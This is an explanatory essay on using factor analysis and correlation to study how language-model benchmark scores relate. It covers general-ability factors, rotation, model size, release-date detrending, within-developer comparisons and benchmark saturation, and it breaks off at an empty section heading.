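A benchmark's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the benchmark's variation that the factor accounts for. The specific part covers luck, scoring quirks and any skill that no other benchmark tests.

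The equation implies that the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings, so we can check it even though nobody can observe the factor directly. Fitting the equation means finding the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations at once.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) fitted one factor to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, all from Artificial Analysis. GPQA Diamond has the highest loading, 0.943, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, has the lowest, 0.768. The correlation between them should therefore be about 0.943 × 0.768 = 0.72. The factor accounts for 89% of the variation in GPQA Diamond scores, 59% in Humanity's Last Exam scores, and 75% on average across the ten benchmarks.

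Principal component analysis does not separate what benchmarks share from what is specific to each, so its components mix the two. Suppose three benchmarks all correlate at 0.5. Factor analysis can reproduce these correlations with a single factor that has a loading of 0.71 on each benchmark and accounts for 50% of the variation. The first principal component accounts for 67%, because it includes some of the variation specific to each benchmark. With twelve such benchmarks the component's share would be 54%, so the choice between the two methods matters most for small sets.

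### Rotation: one fit, several descriptions

With two or more factors, many different sets of loadings fit equally well. In an invented example with two coding benchmarks and two science benchmarks, the coding benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.80, and so do the science benchmarks, but a coding benchmark and a science benchmark correlate at 0.48. Each row of this table reproduces those correlations exactly.

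| Description | Loadings of each coding test | Loadings of each science test | Correlation between the factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability and tilt | 0.80 and +0.40 | 0.80 and −0.40 | 0 |
| Coding and science, uncorrelated | 0.85 and 0.28 | 0.28 and 0.85 | 0 |
| Coding and science, correlated | 0.89 and 0 | 0 and 0.89 | 0.60 |

Moving from one row to another is called rotation. Researchers usually rotate until each benchmark loads highly on as few factors as possible, which makes the factors easier to name. But we can't tell from the scores which row is right, because all three predict the same correlations.

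Rotation can hide a dominant factor. In the top row, general ability accounts for 80% of the variation the benchmarks share. In the other rows, coding and science account for half each. In the bottom row, general ability still appears as the correlation of 0.60 between the coding and science factors.

### When to stop adding factors

Adding a factor always improves the fit, so researchers need a rule for when to stop. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applies several such rules to the same scores, which cover twelve benchmarks and 96 entries from Artificial Analysis. Each entry is a model at one effort setting. The two largest components have sizes of 9.53 and 0.91.

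Kaiser's rule, an older method that keeps every component larger than 1, gives one factor. Parallel analysis also gives one, because random numbers would produce a second component of up to about 1.57, which is larger than the one in the data. A plot of the component sizes flattens after the first, which also suggests one factor. But the Bayesian information criterion, which balances better fit against a penalty for each extra parameter, gives four.

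Later factors have difficulty passing parallel analysis when the first is this large. The sizes of all twelve components add up to 12, so the first leaves only 2.47 for the rest. The second would have to take 64% of that remainder to pass. It takes 37%, compared with the 9% it would get if the eleven remaining components split the remainder evenly. Chance also makes the split uneven, but a result of "one factor" here does not rule out other factors.

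### From one factor to eight

Burnell and colleagues published the first factor analysis of language models in 2023, using 29 models and 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Kearns (2025) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the three factors fit the data poorly by the usual standards, which Burnell and colleagues had expected with so few models.

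A year later, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and twelve tests. They first grouped the tests by abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. Theirs is the study best known for a single general factor, but they needed two factors to fit the data: a general one that accounted for about 66% of the variation, and a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

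The more recent studies differ even more in how many factors they find. Haznitrama and colleagues used parallel analysis and kept one factor. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. The eight factors include general language understanding, reading long documents, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning.

#### Different tasks

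The 44 tasks include judging whether a film review is positive, summarising news stories, answering medical exam questions and detecting social bias. The ten benchmarks that gave a single factor are mostly difficult tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. A more varied set can support more separate factors, because a skill can appear as a factor only if several tests need it. A skill that only one test needs is counted in that test's specific part. Ten benchmarks also have too few correlations to determine the loadings of more than six factors, so they could not have given eight.

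Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models a picture version of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Scores on it had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to be sure, but the single factor may describe the tests that leaderboards include rather than everything a model can do.

#### Different models and different rules

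The general factor will also be larger when the list runs from very weak models to very strong ones, for the same reason that the correlation in Amin's panel is higher across all 34 models than among the best coders.

Maimon and colleagues chose the number of factors using Kaiser's rule and required the factors to account for 85% of the variation together. Kaiser's rule gives little protection against chance here, because random numbers for 60 models and 44 tasks would typically produce more than a dozen components with eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis might well have kept fewer than eight factors.

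When Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models at random, the directions of the eight factors shifted by less than 14 degrees on average, which is some evidence that the factors are more than noise. However, some of the factors are weak. The highest loading on "social and ethical judgment" is 0.38, so this factor accounts for at most about 14% of the variation in any task.

They also compared their factors with principal components, using 13 models that people had rated on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between two models' answers. The average of a model's eight factor scores had a correlation of 0.73 with its Arena rank, compared with 0.28 for the average of its component scores and about 0.86 for a plain average of its task scores. Factors may be easier to interpret than components, but these results give no reason to prefer them to a plain average for predicting which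 models people prefer.

#### Different rotations

The disagreement between one factor and eight is smaller than it looks. Maimon and colleagues require the factors to be uncorrelated, as in the middle row of the invented example. This requirement spreads any general ability across all eight. The same fit could equally be described as one general ability and seven differences between models, and the study would then look much more like the others.

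### Model size as a hidden common cause

A general factor could also arise because some models are larger than others. Larger models have more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and usually score higher on almost everything. Two benchmarks can therefore correlate even if nothing else connects the skills they test. Burnell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between the comprehension factor and the logarithm of model size. Ilić and Gignac found that size accounted for about 25% of the variation in their general factor.

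Kearns investigated this with 4,395 open models and 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. Model size alone accounted for 12% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. Two tasks at the top of that range would correlate at 0.52 even if size were all they had in common.

The average correlation across all pairs of tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts. Size explains some of the average correlation, but three-quarters of it remains.

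#### The structured capabilities model

Kearns then built size into the factor analysis itself. This "structured capabilities model" has two levels:

capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

transformed score = sum of (loading × capability) + specific part

Each of five capabilities has its own weight for size, so size can matter much more for one than for another. The transformation lets scores follow an S-shaped curve between the guessing score and 100%, much as in the ECI.

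In an ordinary factor analysis of the same data, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation and the next for 16%. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the ordinary analysis was an artifact of model size.

The comparison doesn't support this conclusion, because the structured model differs from the ordinary one in transforming the scores as well as adding size. Kearns also fitted a version with the transformation but without size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size to the transformed data therefore made almost no difference to the shares. Zhu originally read the thesis as showing that correcting for size had lowered the largest factor's share from 72% to 41%, but later called that reading mistaken.

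The transformation may not have weakened the general ability. The five factors can correlate, and those correlations could reflect a general ability, as in the bottom row of the invented example. When Zhu applied a similar transformation to the percentage scores from Artificial Analysis, the largest factor's share rose from 74.5% to 91.8%.

The thesis does show that including model size improves the fit by more than enough to justify the extra parameters, according to the Bayesian information criterion. The evidence that the structured model predicts better is weaker. Kearns left out one task at a time and predicted the scores of the best 20% of models on it. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 70% of the advantage came from a single task, in which models read a description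 of a person's day and work out when that person could have been free to do something else.

#### A cause is not an illusion

If larger models really are better at most things, their general ability is real and size is one of the reasons for it. Hardy and colleagues treat size this way in their analysis of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They estimated its effect on the general ability behind all six benchmarks and on the ability specific to each, accounting for training type and submitter. The coefficient for size was 1.05 for general ability, 0.52 for the knowledge specific to MMLU-Pro, and between −0.08 and 0.13 for the abilities specific to the other five benchmarks. Larger models did better on reasoning tests mostly because they were better in general.

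The cause of a correlation still matters for judging a release. If coding and science scores rise together because models get larger, a developer who trains a larger model can expect both to improve, but one who gives a model of the same size more coding practice can't rely on the correlation for better science scores. Leading developers rarely publish their models' sizes, so readers often can't tell which of these happened.

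### Six structures compared

The studies so far mostly derive the factors from the data. Researchers can also specify several possible structures in advance and test which fits best, which is called confirmatory factor analysis. Hardy and colleagues compared six such structures using answers to individual questions. The simplest treats the benchmarks as unrelated, and another assumes a single general ability. The other four combine or connect the abilities in different ways.

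| Structure | Misfit (RMSEA) | Prediction of held-out answers (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six abilities that all depend on a general one | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| General ability plus six unrelated specific ones (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| General ability plus six correlated specific ones | 0.04 | 0.77 |

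RMSEA measures how far the correlations implied by a structure are from the real ones, allowing for the structure's complexity. By convention, values up to 0.06 are excellent and up to 0.10 are acceptable. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher predicted chance of being correct, under the structure, than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing would give 0.5.

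The structure with correlated specific abilities has the lowest misfit, 0.04, but it is much worse at predicting answers that were not used to fit it, so it probably fits some of the noise. Hardy and colleagues prefer the plain bifactor structure, in which each answer depends on general ability and one ability specific to its benchmark. Its misfit is only 0.01 higher, and it predicts as well as any of the others.

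The bifactor structure adds six factors to a single general ability, but this gives only a modest gain, lowering misfit by 0.01 and improving prediction by 0.05. Six unrelated abilities predict as well as the bifactor structure, because answers to other questions on the same benchmark are very informative. But their misfit is high because they wrongly imply that benchmarks are uncorrelated.

Even the specific abilities may not correspond neatly to the benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues repeated the analysis after assigning questions to benchmarks at random, and the more flexible structures still fitted well, so some of their good fit comes from flexibility alone. All six structures also underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks are related, so a general ability of this kind doesn't capture everything the benchmarks share.

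### A separate factor or a better prediction

Zhu asks the narrower question of whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure anything that other benchmarks don't. Four of the twelve benchmarks in the study are economic. GDPval covers professional tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 covers work at a computer terminal, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test how well a model uses software tools to serve customers.

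#### The structural test

Zhu tested whether the four economic benchmarks form a separate factor, on which they have high loadings and the other benchmarks don't. Since newer models tend to do better on everything, Zhu first removed the part of each score that the release date predicts. Parallel analysis still kept only one factor, so the economic benchmarks did not form their own.

When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one. Their loadings were 1.01 for Terminal-Bench 2.1 (a loading can exceed 1 when factors correlate), 0.84 for GDPval, 0.54 for τ³-Banking and 0.50 for τ²-Bench. An older, harder selection of terminal tasks (0.82) and a test of factual knowledge (0.69) also loaded on this factor, so it wasn't purely economic. GPQA Diamond loaded almost entirely on a second factor, and the physics test CritPt on a third. The second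 and third factors correlated at 0.72, so even the three-factor version reflects a good deal of general ability.

#### The predictive test

A predictive test shows whether several factors predict a benchmark better than a single number does. Zhu left out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. To keep the test fair, Zhu made each prediction for models whose scores were not used to estimate the factors.

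The plain average accounted for 77% of the variation in the economic benchmarks, and three factors raised this to 81%. The error fell by 0.037 squared standard deviations (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), about a sixth of the average's error. The reduction was almost the same, 0.038, when only one entry per model was kept. For τ²-Bench alone, the interval for the reduction included zero.

The advantage also holds on the eight non-economic benchmarks, where three factors reduced the error by 0.048 on average, slightly more than on the economic ones. The reduction grew with the number of factors, reaching 0.058 with four.

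These results come from ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights. In two methods based on decision trees, using three factors instead increased the error, by 0.23 and 0.18. Both methods were also less accurate than ridge regression when they used only the average. A decision tree splits the models on one input at a time, so it may not recover a general ability well when that ability is spread across three factors. Consistent with this, one of the three factors on its own accounted for only 11% of the variation.

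For two reasons, the comparison could make the factors look better than they are. First, a plain average gives every benchmark equal weight, and a single index with better weights might narrow the gap. Second, benchmarks similar to the missing one stay in the data, so τ²-Bench helps to predict τ³-Banking, and one set of terminal tasks helps to predict the other. Zhu notes that leaving out all four economic benchmarks together would be a sharper test, but did not run it.

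#### How both results can be true

Parallel analysis sets a much higher standard than the prediction test. To count as a factor under parallel analysis, the second component in the original scores would have had to explain 64% of the variance left over by the first. Even a small pattern can improve predictions if it recurs from model to model. For example, if models that are good at terminal work also tend to do slightly better than expected on banking tasks, that will improve the predictions even when the pattern is far too small to count as a separate factor.

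The structural result is a reason not to treat a new model's high GDPval score as proof of a separate capability for professional work, since most of that score reflects the same general ability as the model's other scores. A developer who announces a breakthrough in "economically valuable work" may be describing an all-round improvement.

The separate scores are still useful for prediction. Someone predicting how a release will do on an untested banking task can improve the estimate by giving extra weight to its results on similar tasks, although the typical error falls only from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations. With errors of that size, a release can easily score half a standard deviation above or below what its other results predict, so such a gap is weak evidence of specialisation.

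## Correlation across models, over time and within one developer

Amin, Epoch AI and Zhu all calculated their correlations on pools of models from many developers, released over months or years. A positive correlation in a pool like that mixes the answers to three questions:

- Among models of the same age, are the ones that are strong in coding also strong in science?
- Do later models score higher on both?
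- When one developer replaces a model, does the new one gain on both?

Someone judging a release mostly wants the last answer, and the pooled correlation can have the opposite sign.

### Two trade-offs and a positive correlation

Suppose two developers have each released three models, with these invented scores:

| Release | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1, first | 50 | 60 |
| Developer 1, second | 55 | 57 |
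| Developer 1, third | 60 | 54 |
| Developer 2, first | 70 | 80 |
| Developer 2, second | 75 | 77 |
| Developer 2, third | 80 | 74 |

Each new release scores 5 points higher in coding and 3 points lower in science than the developer's previous one, so the correlation between the two scores across a developer's releases (the within-developer correlation) is −1 for both developers. But across all six models the correlation is +0.81.

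To see why, we can split the calculation in two. The average scores across all the models are 65 in coding and 67 in science. If we multiply each model's differences from those two averages and add up the products, we get 540. If every model had its own developer's average scores, (55, 57) or (75, 77), the total would be 600. The differences between releases from the same developer therefore contribute only −60. Developer 2 is so far ahead on both benchmarks that the trade-offs between coding and science within each developer have little effect on the correlation.

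The population trend for these six models has a slope of 0.77, so it predicts that a release that gains 5 points in coding will gain about 4 in science. Someone could rely on that trend to choose between the two developers, but it would badly mislead anyone who used it to predict how either developer's next release will change.

A within-developer correlation can hide a pattern too. Suppose a developer's four releases score (50, 60), (58, 61), (60, 69) and (68, 70) on coding and science benchmarks. Both scores rise with each release, and their correlation is +0.85. But the gains between releases are (8, 1), (2, 8) and (8, 1), and their correlation is −1. The developer seems to work on coding and science in turn, which is visible only in the gains.

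### What release dates add

Later models score higher on almost everything. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. Epoch AI warns that this trend will make benchmarks correlate more strongly when their scores span a long period.

Detrending removes the part of each score that the release date predicts. For each benchmark, we fit a line that predicts the score from the release date, then subtract the prediction from each model's actual score. The remainder is how far the model scored above or below the line's prediction for its release date. We then correlate these remainders instead of the scores.

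The correlation after detrending can also be calculated directly:

detrended correlation = (r − a × b) / √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

Here r is the ordinary correlation between the two benchmarks, and a and b are their correlations with the release date. If a and b are both 0.8, two benchmarks related only through the release date will correlate at 0.64. Controlling for the date would reduce an ordinary correlation of 0.82 to (0.82 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.50.

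Detrending comes close to answering the first question, about models of the same age. It doesn't answer the question about a developer's next release, because the detrended scores still come from many developers, and a large model will usually beat a small one from the same month on both tests.

The method can also remove too little or too much. If progress comes in jumps, as it did with the first reasoning models, subtracting a straight line leaves some of the shared rise in the data. But newer models are more capable, so subtracting the trend also removes real progress along with everything else that changed over time. Zhu makes this point about the same adjustment.

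### Krakauer's rise and fall of the general factor

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, detrended a table of scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, covering 2019 to 2025. More than half the table is empty, so the main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five of the best-covered benchmarks. These are MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school maths problems), MATH (competition maths), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond.

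Release date accounted for between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variation in benchmark scores. These two benchmarks would therefore correlate at about √(0.47 × 0.72) = 0.58 even if release date were all they had in common. With the time trend removed, all ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively, and the first principal component still passed parallel analysis.

| | Before detrending | After detrending |
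|---|---|---|
| First component's share of the variation | 90% | 77% |
| Average correlation, as published | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Average correlation, same five benchmarks | about 0.87 | 0.71 |

The last row is a correction. Krakauer's 0.82 is an average over 28 pairs from a different set of eight benchmarks, which doesn't include GPQA Diamond. The size of the first component gives the average for the right five. When K benchmarks have nearly equal weights on that component, as these do, its size is about 1 + (K − 1) × the average correlation. After detrending, this is 1 + 4 × 0.71 = 3.84, which is 77% of 5 and matches the published share. Before detrending, the size was 4.50, so the average correlation must have been about 3.5 / 4, or 0.87. Detrending therefore lowered the average by about 0.16, not by the 0.11 calculated from 0.82.

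Most of the correlation remains either way. Models that scored higher than expected for their release date on one of these benchmarks usually did so on the others.

Zhu found a drop of similar size on newer models, where adjusting for dates lowered the largest factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. But the 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so it could be zero. When Zhu kept only one entry per model, the drop was 24.1 points. A drop is plausible in both studies, but neither measures its size well.

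#### Four models in the last period

Krakauer found the rise and fall named in the paper's title by splitting the models into four periods and repeating the analysis in each, this time without GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
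| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers all began by training larger models on more data, then started to specialise, especially once reasoning models arrived.

The last row can't support this. Krakauer calls it descriptive because four models are too few for a statistical test. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from mid-2024 to remove any real relation between benchmarks, the first component still explained at least 64% of the variation in about one shuffle out of twenty. High percentages arise by chance even more easily with four models, so the 64% in the last row is compatible with a strong general factor or with none.

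The average correlation fell from 0.90 across eight models to 0.73 across seven. For a single pair of benchmarks, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.53 to 0.98 for the first figure and about −0.05 to 0.96 for the second. Averaging over six pairs reduces this uncertainty only a little, because every pair uses the same few models.

Krakauer argues that this fall must be real because dates hardly matter within a period of about six months. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months, so dates could have inflated its correlation more. Average scores (including GPQA Diamond) also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left models less room to differ. Specialisation may have contributed, but these data can't separate it from the other explanations.

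There is some evidence that the relations between benchmarks don't depend on older, weaker models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, reached this conclusion after repeating its main comparisons to check whether such models were responsible for its results.

### Negative correlations that arithmetic forces

Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as trade-offs hidden by the general factor, in which more capability in one skill "comes at the expense of another".

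An average close to −0.24 would have appeared even without any trade-offs. Suppose a model has standardised scores of 1.4, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 on five benchmarks. If all the benchmarks have equal weight, removing the first component means subtracting the model's average, which is 1.0. The leftovers are +0.4, +0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.4, which add up to zero, as differences from an average always do. So for any model, a positive leftover on one benchmark has to come with a negative one on at least one other.

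The size of the effect follows from the variance of that sum. Call the number of benchmarks K, the variance of each leftover v (assuming it is the same for all benchmarks), and the average covariance between two leftovers c. The sum is zero for every model, so its variance is zero as well. The variance of a sum is all the variances plus the covariances of all the ordered pairs:

0 = K × v + K × (K − 1) × c

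c = −v / (K − 1)

average correlation = c / v = −1 / (K − 1)

For five benchmarks the result is −0.25. The weights in Krakauer's first component are nearly equal (0.44 to 0.46), so the published average of −0.24 follows from the arithmetic. Five benchmarks that measured only one general ability plus luck would give the same average.

With four benchmarks, the leftover correlations have to average about −0.33, so most of them will be negative in any period. This weakens another of Krakauer's arguments. Four of the six correlations were negative in both of the middle periods, and Krakauer takes this stability as a sign that the trade-offs are genuine.

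#### What the signs can still show

The individual correlations do contain information, as long as we compare them with −0.25 instead of zero. If the benchmarks shared only a general ability and were equally noisy, all ten pairs would be near −0.25. Two pairs are far above it:

| Pair | Correlation of leftovers | Correlation after detrending |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and GPQA Diamond | +0.59 | +0.86 |
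| GSM8K and HumanEval | +0.53 | +0.90 |
| GSM8K and GPQA Diamond | −0.80 | +0.47 |

This is reasonable evidence of two clusters. Competition maths and graduate science have something in common beyond general ability, and so do school maths and short programming tasks.

The strongly negative pairs, which look like trade-offs between the clusters, add little information beyond the clusters themselves. The ten correlations have to add up to about −2.5, so if two of them are +0.59 and +0.53, the other eight must average about −0.45.

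The bottom row shows why a correlation of −0.80 isn't evidence that developers gave up one skill for the other. Models that did better on GPQA Diamond than on their other tests usually did relatively worse on GSM8K. But models that scored higher than expected for their release date on one of these benchmarks usually did so on the other too, with a detrended correlation of +0.47. If developers had been trading one skill for the other, that correlation should have been negative, or scores on one benchmark should have fallen as scores on the other rose.

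The same arithmetic affects comparisons between developers. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, removed each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty from ratings on LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. They then measured how similar the developers' remaining strengths and weaknesses were. The average similarity was −0.048, on a scale from −1 to 1. When they shuffled the developers at random within each category, the average was −0.051, so the negative value is not evidence that developers avoid each other's specialities. The remaining scores in each category must sum to zero across developers, which forces an average similarity of about −1 / (N − 1) for N developers, or −0.053 for twenty.

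### Releases are not independent observations

Many models are related, but the usual formulas for uncertainty treat each one as a separate draw, like a person picked at random for a survey. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 from the same base model, so anything unusual in that model's pretraining can affect both. Developers also use distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, and this can pass strengths and weaknesses on to a smaller model or to a competitor's. Almost all developers also train on overlapping text from the internet.

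Developers rarely publish these family relations in full, but researchers can estimate them with PhyloLM, a method adapted from genetics. It treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's response as the variant that model carries. The less two models' variants overlap, the greater the genetic distance between them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) applied the method to 30 models while studying when models fail together. PhyloLM works less well on chat models, because their first four characters are often just the polite opening of a reply.

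Similar scores are limited evidence that models are related. *HEARTS* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about health data over time, found strong correlations between the task scores of models in the same family, for GPT, Qwen and Gemini. But hard tasks are hard for most models, so the scores of unrelated models might correlate almost as strongly. A fair test would subtract each task's average score across models, then compare the correlations within families with those between families.

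#### How much the sample shrinks

Survey statisticians have a rule of thumb for samples made up of groups:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of models and m is the average number per developer. ρ measures how similar the contributions of one developer's models to the result are, from 0 (no more similar than those of models from different developers) to 1 (identical).

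Amin's panel has 34 models from ten developers, so m is 3.4. Nobody has measured ρ for this panel, but if it were 0.5, the 34 models would provide about as much information as 15 independent ones. The 95% interval for the corrected correlation of 0.85 would widen from 0.71–0.92 to about 0.60–0.95. The correlation would still be clearly positive, but a difference between two subgroups would be much harder to establish.

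The formula assumes that developers are independent, so distillation between companies and shared training data would reduce the effective sample size further. Testing one model at several settings adds even less information than testing sibling models. Zhu's 96 entries, for example, come from 89 models.

### Following one developer's releases

Comparing each model with its predecessor answers the question about the next release directly. With the corrected scores, the correlation between coding and science across DeepSeek's five releases from V2.5 to V4 Pro is +0.96, and each of the four releases after V2.5 scored higher than its predecessor on both benchmarks.

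| Step | Gain in coding | Gain in science |
|---|---|---|
| V2.5 to V3 | +25.2 | +17.8 |
| V3 to R1 | +2.6 | +12.4 |
| R1 to V3.2 | +29.8 | +8.4 |
| V3.2 to V4 Pro | +6.2 | +10.2 |

But the correlation between the gains is only +0.10, and it becomes −0.11 if we use DeepSeek's own coding score for V2.5 (22.6% instead of 16.8%). DeepSeek's progress was broad, but four steps are far too few to tell whether a large gain in coding usually comes with a large gain in science.

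#### Gemini on nine identical tests

In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave the same nine tests to six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro. The tests resemble parts of a human intelligence test and cover words, memory and pictures.

From one model to the next, 32 scores rose, 4 fell and 9 didn't change. Seven of those nine were already at 100%. Progress was still uneven. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 61.5% on algebra problems described in words and 28.2% on the same kind of problem in pictures. The next model, 2.5 Flash, scored 26 points higher on the word version and 41 points higher on the picture version. Its score for spotting what is missing from a picture fell by 2 points, which is one question out of 49.

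Across the six models, scores for spotting missing parts and for completing visual patterns have a correlation of +0.86. Changes in the two scores have a correlation of −0.03 when each model is compared with the previous one in its own line, either Pro or the cheaper Flash, though this leaves only four changes. Comparing each model with the one just before it gives −0.51, which looks like a trade-off, but each of those changes is also a switch between Flash and Pro. The tests are also short. A score near 60% on 49 questions has a standard error of about 7 points, more than the average change of 5 points from one model to the next.

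#### When one step decides the result

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) correlated changes in scores between model generations. They tested three generations each of four lines of small open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on truthfulness, social bias and safety. Of the 40 changes between generations, 47.5% were for the worse. Changes in truthfulness and fairness had a correlation of +0.59.

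Fan and colleagues give an interval of +0.37 to +0.74 for the correlation, but it covers only random variation in each model's answers. Allowing for the fact that there were only eight steps between generations widens the interval to roughly −0.2 to +0.9. The step from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 accounts for most of the correlation. Truthfulness fell by 27 points and fairness by 13 in that step, and the correlation is +0.11 without it.

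#### Uneven gains

Other comparisons of old and new models show that a small change in the average score can hide large changes on individual tasks, though they don't correlate those changes. *GestaltBench* (2026) uses twelve kinds of task to test whether models can see the whole in a picture made of parts. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, the average rose by only 2.9 points, but scores rose by more than 34 points on each of two kinds of task and fell by 33 on one and 13 on another.

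*AutoLab* (2026) gave long research and engineering tasks to four pairs of older and newer models. Three of the newer models did better overall. One of these, MiMo v2.5 Pro, improved at developing AI models but got worse at programming graphics chips. The fourth, Qwen 3.6 Plus, did worse than its predecessor overall, though it was still strong at model development.

These results show that a new release doesn't necessarily improve all skills together. We would need to see the same pattern over many releases to conclude that one skill improved because another got worse.

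#### A hundred changes of flagship

Raman and colleagues come closest to having enough releases. They followed 12 developers through 106 changes of flagship. A developer's flagship is its highest-rated model on LM Arena, and each one has ratings in eight categories, including coding, maths and creative writing.

Developers improved most where they were furthest behind. For every 10 points that a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next flagship gained an extra 4.8 points there. Raman and colleagues used the published uncertainty of the ratings to correct for luck, which could produce this pattern through regression to the mean. The correction barely changed the estimate, from 0.487 to 0.480 extra points per point behind.

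Comparing categories within the same release raised the estimate to 0.95. The calculation already allows for each developer's usual strengths, so we would expect a value near 1 if each flagship's profile varied at random around the developer's usual one. A developer whose latest model is unusually weak at maths would then tend to return to normal with the next, so the estimate need not mean that developers deliberately work on their weaknesses.

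Some strengths and weaknesses do last. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was on the same side of its expected rating in every quarter. For example, Anthropic was always below expectation in the English category, and Cohere was always above it in creative writing. If a coin toss decided the side each quarter, we would expect almost no such streaks over two and a half years. However, a developer can keep the same flagship model for several quarters, so the quarterly results aren't independent.

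#### What a better comparison would need

A study of coding and science gains would need the same tests run in the same way on every release, which developers' announcements rarely provide. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published on 52 benchmarks. Scores on benchmarks of the same type usually rose and fell together. But developers tended to stop reporting a benchmark once their models did well on it, so many series end just as they become long enough to use.

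The study would also have to keep product lines apart and allow for luck in the scores. Each score in the middle of a series counts twice, as the end of one step and the start of the next. A lucky score makes the gain before it look too large and the gain after it too small, so a developer can seem to alternate between skills when it doesn't.

Most of all, the study would need about 29 independent steps from one release to the next to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between gains in two skills. The developers that Raman and colleagues followed had about nine flagship changes each, so the study would have to combine developers while still comparing each release with the same developer's previous one.

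Linguists have a similar problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a hierarchical model that estimates one correlation across language families and another across the languages within them. The same model would suit developers and their releases, but its estimates are imprecise when data are scarce. In one of the paper's examples, the estimated correlation within families is +0.50, with a 95% interval from −0.67 to +0.98.

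The ratings that Raman and colleagues collected could support a first attempt to test whether gains in coding and maths go together, since all 106 changes of flagship have ratings in both. Their analysis relates each gain to the gap before it, not to gains in other categories.

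## When a benchmark stops separating models

Comparing a developer's models across years of releases requires a benchmark that stays useful for that long, and many don't. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Akhtar and colleagues surveyed 60 widely used benchmarks in 2026 and found signs of saturation in nearly half. Amin adds that the survey found more saturation among older benchmarks.

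### What a ceiling does to ranks

Even a large improvement in skill raises a benchmark score only a little when the score is already near 100%. Suppose a new model has twice its predecessor's odds of solving each task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A score of 50% would rise to about 67%, but a score of 95% would rise only to about 97.4%.

Luck doesn't shrink as quickly. On 500 tasks, the number in SWE-bench Verified, the 17-point gap is more than five times its standard error, but the 2.4-point gap is only twice its standard error. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the weaker model would come out ahead about one time in ten. (This treats all questions as equally hard and the two models' results as independent.)

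Models can tie on a benchmark before they reach its ceiling. On a coding benchmark from Snorkel AI (2026), Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 33 tasks to the required standard. They had only 13 of those tasks in common, and together they solved 55 different tasks. At a ceiling the overlap would be far larger, because two models that each solve 97% of a benchmark's tasks must have at least 94% of the tasks in common.

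### What a narrow range does to correlations

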